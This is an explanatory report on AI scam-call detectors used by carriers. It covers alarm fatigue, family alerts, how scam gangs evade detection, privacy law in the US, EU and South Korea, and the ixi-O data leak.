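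*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many said they contact a trusted relative directly when something seems suspicious. They have to become suspicious first, and an in-call alert could cause that. The alert would prompt them to do something they already do, which is probably easier than deciding alone that a caller claiming to be a prosecutor is a fraud.

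### What false warnings do to trust

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to an alarm the more often it has been false. A detector with the 1% false-positive rate assumed earlier would give a customer who receives five calls a day about 18 false alarms a year.

Suppose the customer starts with no opinion about the detector, as if they had seen one correct alarm and one false one. After a year of false alarms, they would estimate a 1 in 20 chance that the next alarm is right. Their distrust would be reasonable, since the true chance is below 1 in 100. The power-station operators Axelsson discusses stopped trusting alarms that were right far more often than that.

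KT's published figures suggest that its detector alerts much less often, about once every 2,100 calls. The same customer would get an alert about every 14 months. Alert fatigue is unlikely at that rate, but the customer may have forgotten what the alert means by the time it sounds.

In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested five large language models on Chinese call transcripts, asking for a verdict after each speaker's turn. The study had no human participants, but it shows where many false alarms come from. On artificial calls, whose honest examples deliberately contained suspicious words, the models caught nearly every scam, but four of the five had a precision of only 0.70 to 0.77. They often flagged honest calls that involved identity checks, financial details or urgent decisions. In one, the detector raised the alarm when an airline agent rebooking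 a flight mentioned payment of the change fee.

Letting the models answer "uncertain" raised one model's precision from 0.70 to 0.85 and lowered its recall from 1.00 to 0.94. Shen and colleagues warn that false alerts could lead people to ignore the detector or turn it off. Their warning is plausible, but their experiment could not measure this effect.

Data on call labels could supply the missing evidence. If wrong labels led O2's customers to pay less attention to labels, the 42% gap between how often they answer labelled and unflagged calls would shrink over time. O2 has probably measured that gap only once, although publishing it every quarter would cost the company almost nothing.

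### Who has the feature switched on

Bell's customers get labels on incoming calls whether they want them or not. Most in-call detectors require the customer to do something first:

| Service | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|
| Samsung Phone app | Install nothing, but have One UI 8.0 or later |
| SK Telecom A.Dot | Download the app and turn detection on |
| LG Uplus ixi-O | Download the app |
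| KT WhoWho | Download two apps on an Android phone |
| Google Scam Detection | Turn it on in the phone app's settings |

KT's requirement dates from February 2026, when Asia Business Daily reported that the science ministry had urged people to use these services over the Lunar New Year. The requirement may have changed with version 3.0 in November. The ministry's appeal did not include the share of customers who use any of the services.

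KT analysed 14.6 million calls between 22 January and the end of June 2025, or about 91,000 a day. As a rough guess, about 18,000 people were using the detector if KT analysed five calls a day for each user, or about 91,000 if it analysed one. South Korea has about 52 million people, so either figure would help to explain why national losses kept rising that year.

The KAIST interviews suggest that those early users were people who had come close to a scam, since they wanted the app and people who felt too clever to fall for one did not. Making detection a standard function, as Samsung has done, reaches the confident group without having to persuade them that they are at risk. It also means some people will have a detector analysing their calls without ever having thought about it, including people who would find it as unpleasant as the KAIST participants did.

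### Telling the family

On 27 April 2026, SK Telecom introduced Family Care for people an alert might not stop. When its detector suspects voice phishing, it also notifies guardians the customer has registered. According to DigitalToday's *SKT adds family care feature to A.Dot Phone*, a customer can register up to ten, including friends. Guardians can use any carrier, and those without the app receive a text message. 헤럴드경제's *보이스피싱 의심되면 가족에게 문자 보내요* (2026) reports that LG Uplus added text alerts to relatives on 25 November.

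The Jinju case supports this, because the victim changed their mind only after a colleague expressed doubts. On Android, SK Telecom also notifies guardians when the customer tries to call the emergency numbers 112 or 119. If a gang has infected a phone and urges the victim to call the police, that call could alert the guardians, provided the malware does not block the notification.

*I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analyses posts on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba about older people in scams. Family warnings often failed while the older person still trusted the scammer, and some trusted a new scheme even after their family had recovered money from the last one. The study recommends turning to trusted doctors, old friends or others outside the family, because arguments at home often end in anger or denial.

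These posts probably exaggerate how hard it is to persuade victims, since people who convince a parent in five minutes have little reason to ask strangers for help. The victims who believed most firmly were also in long relationships, such as romance scams. A fake prosecutor has had only minutes or hours to win the victim's trust, so a daughter's phone call may be more likely to work.

The customer registers the guardians and so has agreed to the monitoring on paper, though the person at the other end of the call has not. In practice an adult child may set up the app, and the parent may not realise that false alarms also go to the family, to as many as ten guardians at once. Detectors are most likely to misjudge honest calls about debts, loans and police matters, which people may also want to keep from their children.

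The caller-identification company Truecaller offers family groups of up to five people, in which an administrator can remotely end a member's suspected scam call on Android, according to TechRepublic's *Truecaller Gives Families a Way to Stop Scam Calls Remotely* (2026). Truecaller says that the administrator cannot read members' messages or see their location or non-spam call history, and that members receive a privacy notice with the invitation.

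Ending a call requires stronger evidence than issuing an alert does, but the relative who decides whether to end it has not heard the conversation. The scammer can also ring back. A carrier could reduce the loss of privacy by notifying guardians only if the customer stays on the line for a minute or two after the strongest alert. Customers who recognised a false alarm could dismiss it before their family heard about it, but a scammer could also tell a victim to dismiss a correct one.

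## How scammers adapt: experiments and police cases

Telling a victim to dismiss an alert would take a gang almost no effort. The methods that police and carriers have uncovered take more work. Most of them change the number the victim sees or the route of the call, but barely change the conversation.

### Foreign calls with Korean numbers

Kim Jae-han, who heads international crime investigations at Busan police, told the broadcaster KNN that people suspect a scam when a call comes from abroad and don't answer it. Gangs avoid this by using relay devices. The caller connects to the device over the internet, and the device places an ordinary mobile call through one of its SIM cards. The victim sees that card's number, which begins with 010 like other Korean mobile numbers.

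On 12 May 2026, the police and KT began a joint operation against these devices. KT's AI picked out suspicious phone lines, and police followed them up across the country. They found 115 relay stations, seized 5,580 devices and caught 84 people who had installed or managed them, 54 of whom they detained, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Crack Down on 115 '010 Number Manipulation' Relay Stations*. *Police Seize 5,000+ '010 Number Spoofing' Relays, Arrest 54* (Yoo, 2026) reports that gangs usually put the devices in motels and studio flats and recruit installers by offering well-paid part-time work.

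Police credited the operation with a 19% fall in voice-phishing losses between April and May. This is weak evidence because the operation covered only the last 20 days of May and coincided with several other measures. The monthly number of cases was also almost the same from May to July as from February to April.

Gangs have kept using relays since then. In October, Daegu police announced that they had caught 17 people whose relays led to losses of 340 million won, according to 서울신문. The same month, Busan police announced 101 arrests and the seizure of 400 devices and about 5,000 SIM cards. The group had flushed suspended cards down a toilet, and someone clearing the blocked drain found them. Korean members opened SIMs in their own names and sold them for 60,000 to 120,000 won each.

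Those prices help explain why suspending numbers does not stop the gangs. The average loss of about 50 million won per case would buy more than 400 SIMs at the higher price. Suspending a number still helps if it happens before a scam call succeeds, so speed probably matters more than the number of SIMs disabled.

Operators also hide and move the equipment. Asia Business Daily's *Preventive Investigation Effect Focused on 8 Major Crime Methods* shows a battery-powered relay that police found in a doghouse. Two managers moved their equipment from motel to motel between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial News. They worked for a "no-show" scam, in which criminals place bogus bulk orders with businesses. One large network had caused losses of about 7.8 billion won by the time Sejong police broke it up in July 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Disguised as 010*.

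Relays weaken pre-answer scoring because they hide that a call comes from abroad, and each new SIM starts without a bad reputation. KT's contribution to the operation shows that some metadata still reveals relays, but news reports do not describe the signs its model uses. An obvious sign would be a group of numbers in one motel room that make many calls and receive almost none.

Detectors that analyse the words are unaffected, because the fake prosecutor still has to say the same things. Synthetic-voice detection may be slightly less accurate, because the caller's voice crosses the internet before it enters the mobile network, which can add a round of compression.

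American carriers face a similar problem. Panellists in Broadband Breakfast's *How to Fight Back Against Fraudulent Robocalls* (2026) warned that anti-fraud tools cannot keep up with scammers who combine cheap internet calling with AI.

### Apps that redirect calls to the gang

Malicious apps like the one in the Jinju case have existed for years. In September 2026, Busan police arrested a suspect who had flown in from China. They accuse the suspect of making an app that intercepts calls and supplying it to a gang between May 2018 and January 2019, when 125 people lost about 1 billion won, according to ZDNet Korea. The suspect denies the charges.

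Call redirection undermines every check that relies on the number, because the victim dials 112 and sees 112 on the screen. It can also weaken detection during the call. SK Telecom's detector skips the official business numbers in its directory, so it might not analyse a call that malware has redirected from one of them. The victim would then depend on the company's separate warning about redirected calls.

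Where the detector does run and the malware doesn't interfere with it, the conversation contains the same evidence as before. The malware also still has to contact the gang's servers, which carriers track. SK Telecom finds the servers' addresses with an AI program that analyses malicious apps police have obtained. Choi reports that the program cut analysis time by about 81% and helped to identify 475 servers in three months. But the program needs a copy of the app, so a gang with a new app and new servers has some time before the carrier can recognise them.

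A customer whose phone is already infected can check a caller most safely without using that phone. In an LG Uplus announcement, Shim Mu-song, who leads a phishing investigation unit at Seoul police, advises people who doubt that an officer is genuine to walk into the nearest police station.

### Messaging apps and cloned voices

Scammers weaken both pre-answer scoring and in-call detection when they call through WhatsApp or Telegram. The carrier transports encrypted data and has no call record to score, and in-call detectors built into a phone's calling app don't normally cover these calls.

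GSMA's *Airtel* reports that fraud in India has shifted to messaging apps as carriers' defences have improved. It gives no figures for the shift, and Airtel has an interest in claiming it because the company wants regulators to extend security rules to those apps. The South Korean police figures do not prove such a shift either, and nearly all voice phishing there still reaches victims by phone or text.

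Carriers can still act when a scammer sends a link. When a customer opens a link, including one from WhatsApp or Telegram, Airtel checks the web address and blocks the page if the address is on its blocklist or matches a known fraud pattern. GSMA reported that Airtel had blocked 187,154 fraudulent domains. This doesn't stop a scammer who only talks, though the customer's bank can still notice an unusual payment.

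Evidence about synthetic voices is more limited. In 전자신문's *[ET시론] 우회하는 보이스피싱, 대응 고삐를 늦출 수 없다* (2026), Lee Sang-joong, head of the Korea Internet & Security Agency, writes that criminals clone relatives' voices to make urgent requests for money. The article is an opinion piece and gives no number of cases.

A cloned voice would weaken voiceprint matching, because a copy of the daughter's voice will not resemble any known criminal's. It could also pass Ericsson's proposed check that the caller sounds like the person registered to the number. Carriers could still analyze the words and the call metadata, and synthetic-voice detection is designed for this case, though it has problems on telephone lines. However, a model trained mainly on calls from fake officials could miss a call from a "daughter" who needs money today, because it may contain few of the phrases in a fake prosecutor's script.

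### Reworded scripts in the laboratory

A gang could also keep the same number and voice but change what the caller says. *Talking Like a Phisher* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording scam scripts with a language model made them harder to detect. The study used 609 transcripts of real Korean scam calls and 609 everyday conversations to train and test ten classifiers. These were simple programs that classify a transcript by how often particular words appear in it, unlike the language models that Korean carriers use.

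On average, the classifiers labeled 97.7% of the original transcripts correctly, but they caught only about 81% of the reworded scams. The first figure covers both scams and honest calls, while the second covers only scams. About half of the original transcripts were scams, so even if every mistake had been a missed scam, the classifiers would have caught about 95% of the original scams. Rewording therefore raised the share of missed scams from at most 5% to nearly 19%.

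The experiment may understate the problem. Li, Manickam and colleagues reworded all 609 scams, but about two-thirds of the original data had gone into training the classifiers. Many of the reworded calls were therefore based on calls in the training data, whereas a gang could write a script unlike any in that data.

It may also overstate the problem, because a script that fools a classifier is useless to a gang if it no longer fools the victim. The researchers used software to check that the reworded scripts kept a similar meaning, but nobody judged whether they would still persuade anyone. In the paper's only printed example, neither the original nor the reworded version contains a demand for money.

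### Which detectors held up better

The ten classifiers' losses varied widely. A random forest lost about 3 percentage points, while one form of gradient boosting lost 31 and missed more than a third of the reworded scams. Both methods combine many decision trees, each of which sorts calls through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest trains its trees separately on random parts of the data and combines their votes. Gradient boosting trains its trees in sequence, each one to correct the errors of those before it.

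Voting may help because no single word matters to every tree, but Li, Manickam and colleagues did not test this. Four other versions of gradient boosting lost only 12 to 14 points, so the details of a model matter as well as its type. The study included no reworded honest calls. The random forest may have kept its score partly by treating most talk about bank accounts as suspicious, which would cause many false alarms on a real network.

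The study did not test an obvious defence, which is to train the model on reworded scams. Some evidence supports another approach, telling the model how scams work. Sim and Kim took a published analysis that divides each of eight kinds of voice phishing into three to eight stages, and condensed the stages into the 11 warning signs in their prompt. GPT-4o scored passages of the training calls against these signs, and the smaller Llama 3 model learned to reproduce the scores.

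This version did better than one that Sim and Kim trained to reason step by step without the signs, and better than one that had both the signs and the reasoning. A good description of the crime was apparently more useful to a small model than practice at explaining its answers.

Their difficult test does not show whether rewording helps scams avoid detection, because nobody had altered its scams for that purpose. An earlier detector from the same group provides slightly more relevant evidence. It used a version of GPT-3.5 with 19 warning signs, and its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% across five combinations of training and test data. An older type of language model without the signs ranged from 89% to 97%. The GPT model was also much larger, so the signs may not explain the difference.

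### Changing the words or changing the demand

The hope behind such detectors is that a gang can easily change its words but not what it needs from the victim. One person can write a new script in a few hours, and every caller can read from it the next morning. The demand is harder to change because the gang earns nothing unless the victim sends money, hands over cash or gives up control of an account. The gang also needs secrecy to keep away people like the colleague in Jinju, and urgency so that the victim pays before having time to check.

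Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang's calls produce 20 payments a month and a detector cuts this to 10. If the gang gets past the detector with a new script, it is back to 20 after a few hours' work. Suppose instead that the detector reacts to the demand for secrecy, so the gang stops telling victims to keep the call secret. If half of the victims then talk to somebody who stops them, the gang still gets only 10 payments and has gained nothing by evading the detector.

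One of the Busan cases fits this argument. Between 2013 and 2015, a gang based in China promised people loans and told 145 of them to pay first for a better credit rating and a guarantee. Police say the gang's leader had learned the method from an earlier gang. When they announced his arrest in October 2026, they were still warning the public about callers who ask for guarantee fees in advance. Gangs had kept making this demand for more than a decade while adopting new apps and new ways of hiding their numbers.

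But scammers do change tactics, as when they moved from offering fake loans to impersonating prosecutors, replacing the promise of a benefit with fear. Cho and Seo found that a detector trained on only one type can fail on the other. A list of warning signs can cover both types, but someone has to add a new sign when a new type appears.

A gang can also demand money outside the calls that the detector monitors. The first call may only persuade the victim to install a malicious app, with the request for money following in a message or in a second call that the app redirects. A detector triggered only by talk of money would miss the first call. One triggered by secrecy or urgency might catch it, but would raise more false alarms.

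The mixed results with tactic labels in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* suggest that tactics are hard to recognise. A tactic detector would therefore be more robust only if it could reliably identify tactics in unfamiliar phrasing, which rewording makes harder.

The argument is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A fair test would run a word-based detector and a tactic-based one on the same reworded scams, with both set to the same false-positive rate on reworded honest calls. People would also have to judge which scams still sounded convincing, so that scripts no criminal would use could be left out of the results.

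### Do gangs test their scripts against detectors?

None of the police cases described here shows a gang testing its scripts on a carrier's detector before using them, though a gang could do so because the services are available to the public.

The closest documented behaviour involves links in text messages. LG Uplus announced that criminals who learned that a link had been blocked began to disguise its address, and that it caught about 62,000 altered links in the six months to January 2025. Criminals can quickly tell when a link is blocked, because the page stops receiving visitors. It is harder for them to tell why a call failed, because the victim may have seen a warning, recognised the scam or had to go to work.

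Lee Sang-joong argues that gangs change their methods as soon as they sense a crackdown, moving from calls to texts and from texts to social media. Lee is describing a change of channel, which relays and messaging apps also support, rather than a change of script to beat a particular classifier.

A carrier could look for the missing evidence by running its detector each month on newly reported scam calls and comparing the recall with that on older ones. A gradual decline would suggest that scams were changing in the ordinary way. A sudden drop for one type of scam, soon after a detector update, would be a reason to suspect that somebody was testing the detector.

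## Privacy: what the law allows, what regulators approved and what has leaked

A carrier that tests its detector on newly reported scams needs recordings of those calls, but the scammers never agreed to be recorded. Consent is also a problem on ordinary calls, because a customer can agree to have a call analysed but the other person, who is nearly always honest, usually has no choice.

Most countries protect the content of calls more strictly than call metadata. They differ on whose consent is required, and it is often unclear whether a program on the customer's own phone counts as an outsider listening in.

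### The United States

Section 2511 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to intercept a phone call unless one party agreed beforehand and the purpose is lawful. A customer who turns on Google's Scam Detection has agreed, so federal law does not require the caller's permission.

Phone companies also have their own exemption, which lets their staff intercept a call when this is necessary to provide the service or to protect the company's rights or property. But a company that serves the public may use "service observing or random monitoring" only for mechanical or quality checks. The exemption therefore fits protecting a carrier's network better than protecting its customers' savings. Running every conversation through a classifier would come close to the prohibited monitoring, so it would be safer for a carrier to ask customers first. AT&T has a further argument for its digital receptionist,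 which talks to the caller itself and is arguably a party to that part of the call.

Carriers have more freedom with metadata. Section 222 of the Communications Act limits what they may do with customers' call records, but lets them use the records to protect customers from fraudulent or abusive use of the network. Pre-answer scoring fits that wording well.

About a dozen states have stricter laws than the federal government. In California, section 632 of the Penal Code prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential call without everyone's consent, and anyone recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation. California lets one party record secretly to gather evidence of certain crimes, including extortion and kidnapping, but not ordinary fraud. A call is not confidential if the parties should expect someone to be recording it, so Google has a legal reason to play a beep on monitored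 calls, as well as a reason of courtesy.

On-device analysis helps because the software company has no access to the conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google because its software had transcribed their calls for the companies' customer service. In February 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that Google could count as an outsider if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models, even if it never did. By that test, a program that sends no data off the phone is more like the customer's own equipment. A court might still have to decide whether a transcript that exists for a few seconds is a recording.

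Illinois also requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint. An Illinois appeals court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that Apple had not collected its users' fingerprints and face data, because the data stayed on the users' devices and under their control. A phone maker could make the same argument about matching voices on the phone. But Apple's users had chosen to scan their own fingers, while callers would not have chosen to have their voices matched. The US Federal Communications Commission asked about the privacy of in-call detection in its 2024 proposal on AI calls, but it can't settle these state-law questions by itself.

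### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's ePrivacy Directive (2002) requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting calls without "the consent of the users concerned". Lawyers usually read the plural to mean everyone on the call. On that reading, one customer's agreement would not let a carrier analyse speech in its network. Article 15 allows member states, but not carriers, to make exceptions for preventing and detecting crime, so a national law could authorise such analysis.

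Article 5 also protects traffic data, the directive's term for most call metadata. Article 6 lets a carrier process this data for several purposes, including fraud detection. The directive's preamble mentions fraud in the form of unpaid use of the service, which suggests its drafters had in mind people who cheat carriers. A carrier that scores calls to protect customers from scammers posing as prosecutors has a reasonable case under Article 6, though a less certain one than an American carrier has under section 222.

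A detector that runs only on the customer's phone may fall outside the ban on interception, because no one outside the call obtains its content. But the directive also requires consent before a company stores or reads information on a customer's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the customer has requested. A detector that the customer turns on has a stronger claim to that exception than one that is on by default.

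Criminal-voice matching would be harder to justify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using voiceprints to identify people except on specific grounds. One is explicit consent, which a scammer won't give. Another is a substantial public interest set out in law, so a government would probably have to pass legislation first.

### South Korea

South Korea's Protection of Communications Secrets Act punishes wiretapping with one to ten years in prison. People may record their own calls, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that an outsider who records a call with only one party's consent is wiretapping. Where the analysis happens therefore matters more than it does under US federal law. A detector on the phone can pass as the customer's own tool, but a carrier that obtained the audio would be an outsider and would need both parties' consent.

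LG Uplus follows this line in its collection of original call audio, described in *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집* (박, 2026). It normally collects a recording only if both parties have opted in, but one party's consent is enough if the app has detected voice phishing and the user has reported the call. The company keeps the recordings on servers in South Korea for 18 months, together with details such as the time of detection and whether the caller's voice matched a criminal's. Users who delete the app without separately withdrawing their consent remain enrolled.

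The exception makes sense for scammers, but it relies on both the detector and the customer being right. If the app mistakes a debt collector for a scammer and an annoyed customer reports the call, LG Uplus can keep the debt collector's voice for a year and a half without asking them.

The act also restricts handing over call records, including the numbers and times of calls. A carrier therefore needs a legal basis even to tell a bank that a customer has just spoken to a suspicious number.

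### Reviews before launch

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), offers companies a review before they launch a service, in which the two agree on how the service will comply with the Personal Information Protection Act. A company that keeps to the agreement is exempt from penalties under that act, according to Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*. The exemption does not cover the Protection of Communications Secrets Act.

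SK Telecom's alerts to banks went through this review in 2024. The carrier learns the calling patterns of phishing numbers, which does not require the audio of conversations, and builds a database of suspected numbers. The Industrial Bank of Korea (IBK) uses this database to check in real time whether a customer has made or received a phishing call. Daum's *IBK integrates SK's AI-powered antiphishing technology* reports that the bank may then block a transfer or withdrawal and phone the customer, and that preliminary tests stopped 26 cases.

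Customers cannot easily judge the review's conditions from the announcements. Asia Business Daily's *IBK Industrial Bank, SKT Launch 'AI Voice Phishing Damage and Detection Service'* describes the result as a safe procedure for managing and processing personal information. Customers would also want to know how long the bank keeps an alert and whether a false alert counts against them later, for example when they apply for a loan.

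The PIPC approved a similar service from KT and LG Uplus on 9 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission approved feasibility review*. Lee (2025), in *KT, LG Uplus get PIPC approval for AI-powered phishing-detection model*, describes it as a system for detecting phishing numbers, so it is closer to SK Telecom's number database than to the detectors that analyze conversations. Lee also reports that the carriers requested the review to find privacy risks and possible legal violations before launch.

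Since 4 August 2026, revised rules under South Korea's telecom fraud law have made it easier for banks, carriers and investigators to exchange voice-phishing information, and have given carriers a clearer legal basis for doing so. The country's shared data platform had previously relied mostly on banks, partly because of gaps in the law, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data* (2026).

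The government also had to decide how companies could train detectors on real scam calls, which record victims as well as criminals. Under an agreement that six public bodies announced in June 2024, the Financial Supervisory Service passes recordings from victims' reports to the National Forensic Service, which removes sensitive details before giving the data to companies. The forensic service prepared text versions of about 21,000 calls for SK Telecom.

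A company can change its service after approval, so later checks matter as much as the review. On 26 November 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the PIPC was checking whether reviewed services had put their promised safeguards in place.

### Criminals' voices without their consent

Voiceprint matching needs features that identify a person, so a text without names is of little use for it. The Personal Information Protection Act treats such features as sensitive information, and a company normally needs the person's separate consent to process them. Criminals are unlikely to consent, so the PIPC and the science ministry used a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try out a service under a temporary exemption from a rule. Such exemptions normally last up to two years and can be extended once, so the services will eventually need a permanent legal basis.

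KT received the first exemption after the ten-month review with the PIPC and the forensic service. The reviewed design extracts only features that cannot be used to reconstruct the voice, and it compares them only on the customer's phone. The PIPC also required measures to prevent leaks and misuse and to protect the rights of the people concerned. The government later extended the exemption to LG Uplus and SK Telecom, and in 2026 it allowed Samsung to use the technology in its standard phone app, according to ZDNet Korea.

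Both restrictions have limits. A list of voice features contains no words that a thief could play back, but it can still identify people. Someone with the list and a recording of a suspect could run the same model on the recording and look for a match. Comparing voices on the phone keeps honest callers' voices off the carrier's servers, but every phone must then store the criminals' features in some form. Encryption makes those features harder to extract.

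Critics' strongest practical worry is that an innocent person's voice will match a known criminal's voiceprint. An ordinary false alarm affects one conversation, but an accountant who happens to sound like a known criminal may trigger the warning on call after call, and clients may stop answering without ever saying why. A recording of a scam also contains the victim's voice, so a mistake in separating the two speakers could put the victim on the list of criminal voiceprints.

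The defenders' best argument is that carriers have issued few voiceprint warnings, but that doesn't help any innocent people the system flagged. Callers who never learn of a match cannot ask anyone to correct it, so protecting their rights depends mostly on customers reporting mistakes.

### The ixi-O leak

In June 2025, LG Uplus announced that its synthetic-voice detector stored customer information only on the phone. On 13 November, Choi Yoon-ho, who led the company's work on AI agents, told a press conference that ixi-O's call recordings and summaries were also stored safely on customers' phones, but less than three weeks later strangers could read some of the summaries.

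LG Uplus changed the ixi-O servers on the evening of 2 December 2025. A technician set up a cache wrongly, according to Bizhankook's *'The Most Sensitive Personal Information' AI Call Summaries Trigger Security Warning*. A cache is a temporary store that speeds up repeated requests. From 8 pm, the app showed the call summaries of 36 users to 101 other people who had just installed or reinstalled it. The leak lasted 14 hours, until 10 am the next day, when LG Uplus learned of it from a report that somebody could see other people's calls.

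The exposed data included the summaries, the other party's phone number and the time of each call. It did not include full transcripts, financial information, national identity numbers or the names saved in users' contacts. But a phone number and a summary of what its owner said can be enough to identify and embarrass someone. The count of 36 covers only the app's users. The people they spoke to also lost their privacy, and some may never have heard of ixi-O.

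LG Uplus kept the summaries on a server for six months as a backup, so that customers could recover them after reinstalling the app. The privacy policy disclosed this. It also disclosed that the company had sent full call transcripts to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft to improve service quality, according to Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure... LG Uplus 'Iksio' Personal Information Leak*. Customers who had heard only the advertising would have had a different impression of how the company handled their call data.

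Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Bizhankook that the system had too few safeguards to catch an operating mistake. If LG Uplus had encrypted each summary with a key held only by the customer, the faulty cache would have sent strangers unreadable data. But a customer who lost the phone and had no copy of the key would lose the summaries too.

LG Uplus phoned the affected customers, texted those it could not reach, and reported the leak to the PIPC at about 9 am on 6 December, 71 hours after discovering it. South Korean law gives companies 72 hours to report serious leaks, but this would not normally apply to a leak this small that did not involve hacking. The company described its report as voluntary. Bizhankook and Asia Business Daily published their accounts within days, too early to include any ruling by the regulator.

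The PIPC had already given LG Uplus an award for ixi-O's scam detection in December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *LGU+ Receives Personal Information Protection Commission Award*. In June 2024 it found that SK Telecom's competing app, A.dot, did not keep proper records of who had opened the text files it made from calls, and required better safeguards and clearer information for users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in PIPC investigation into SKT*. Without such records, a company may be unable to tell whether an employee has read the text of a customer's call.

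In both cases, the text came from call summaries, a feature that gives users notes of their conversations, and not from the scam detector. But customers get both features in the same app, and only part of that app is "on-device."

Carriers can also leak data unrelated to these apps. The PIPC blamed a breach at KT on poor control of access to the company's internal network through femtocells, small base stations that fill gaps in mobile coverage. Such weaknesses expose data passing through a carrier's equipment, which is an argument against analysing everybody's speech there.

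### Removing personal details first

Some detectors will still need a server, because the best models are too large for a phone. *One Size Fits All?* proposes a system named MASK, which removes personal details from a transcript on the phone before a larger model analyses it elsewhere. The customer chooses how much to remove. The October 2025 paper compares four methods on transcripts of real Chinese calls:

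- Masking replaces each name, number or place with a label such as "[NAME]".
- Summarising has a small language model on the phone write a short account of the call without personal details.
- Keyword counts record only how often certain telling words appear in each utterance.
- Detail counts record only how many names, phone numbers and similar items each utterance contains.

The table shows the accuracy of four large language models after each treatment:

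| What the model receives | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 97% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Masked transcript | 96% | 98% | 94% | 98% |
| Summary | 88% | 89% | 87% | 86% |
| Keyword counts | 83% | 49% | 67% | 79% |
| Detail counts | 27% | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Masking lowers scores by less than one percentage point on average. The published scores are consistent with a test of 50 scams and 50 honest calls, so most of the differences between the first two rows amount to one or two calls. The exception is Qwen, which flagged none of the honest calls in the full transcripts but about six of the 50 after masking. A scam detector may need to know which bank or police station the caller claims to represent, and masking removes the name.

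Using summaries lowered scores by about ten points, nearly all because of missed scams, as recall fell to between 72% and 78%. A summary that reports a problem with an account may leave out the pressure and secrecy that revealed the scam. Still, sending summaries to a large model gave better results than having the same small model judge the whole call on the phone itself, which reached at most 79% accuracy.

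Keyword and detail counts were nearly useless for detecting scams. With keyword counts, Gemini flagged every honest call. With detail counts, GPT-4o did much worse than guessing, flagging about 31 honest calls and only eight scams. The honest calls may have contained more names and numbers.

Masking removed 100% of the personal details by the paper's measure. But the software that checked for leftover details used the same kind of pattern matching and name recognition as the software that removed them, so it would probably miss the same ones. A transcript with no names can still contain a medical diagnosis and the fact that the speaker runs the only bakery in a village.

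Masking does not solve the consent problem either. The conversation still leaves the phone, and the stricter laws restrict that. The customer alone decides how much of the caller's privacy to give up.

### Could the same scanner look for other things?

On-device analysis avoids most of these risks, but some critics object to the scanning itself. At its developer conference in May 2024, Google demonstrated a phone that warned its owner during a call from a fake bank employee. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, wrote on X that this prepared the way for scanning on everyone's devices. Whittaker considered it a short step from detecting scams to detecting people who seek reproductive care or plan to report an employer's wrongdoing. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, warned that phones might one day have to prove they had scanned a message before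 a service would deliver it.

The technical part of this argument is sound. The program that flags a caller who claims to be a prosecutor and asks for a cheque is a general language model. A developer can retrain it or change its instructions to make it look for something else, and the phone's owner would see no difference. A company that already scans calls also could not tell a government that scanning them is impossible.

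Apple faced similar objections in 2021, when it planned to check customers' photos for known images of child abuse before they reached its cloud storage. It dropped the plan in 2022 and later said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Google had already described its feature as optional and on-device in May 2024, so the critics were objecting to what might come later. The version it released to testers that November was off by default, and Google said the feature did not keep audio or transcripts on the phone after a call or send them to its servers. These limits, along with the beep and the exclusion of saved contacts, address most worries about the current product. Some people will still dislike it, like the KAIST participant who felt almost wiretapped.

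A working scam detector would make it easier for a government to demand that calls be scanned, because the detector already runs during live calls and its makers have already persuaded the public to accept it. Defenders can also argue that a government determined to scan calls would not need a scam detector to start from, since phones already transcribe dictation and voicemail, and they are right about the technology.

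The privacy risk depends largely on who receives the detector's result. If a warning goes only to the customer, a government has nothing to collect, and repurposing the detector would require a new reporting channel as well as a new model. Some such channels exist in South Korea, where KT has arranged to send its alerts to banks and SK Telecom's app can notify guardians. These help customers when the alert is right, but they also mean that other people can receive a program's judgement about a private conversation.

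ixi-O went from a promise of storage only on the phone to optional collection of original audio in about 14 months. It was still looking only for scams, and LG Uplus asked for consent, so this is weak evidence for Whittaker's prediction. It is better evidence that a company's current design doesn't tell customers what the app will collect later.

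## What governments require of carriers

LG Uplus chose to analyse its customers' calls and later to collect some of the audio. No law required it to do either. None of the seven jurisdictions compared here (the United States, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Britain and the European Union) obliges carriers to analyse what people say on the phone. Their rules fall into four groups:

- Duties to authenticate or block numbers. These are the most common.
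- Duties to look for scams and act on them, as in India and Australia.
- Liability for victims' losses, which falls mostly on banks.
- Permission or practical help for companies that analyse speech, which goes furthest in South Korea.

### Numbers that carriers must sign or block

Under the TRACED Act of 2019, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires STIR/SHAKEN signatures on the internet-based parts of the phone network. Large carriers had to start signing calls by 30 June 2021, and nearly all the others by the end of 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that the large carriers have almost finished adopting the signatures, but only about 45% of all call traffic carries the highest grade. Older equipment and calls from abroad account for much of the gap.

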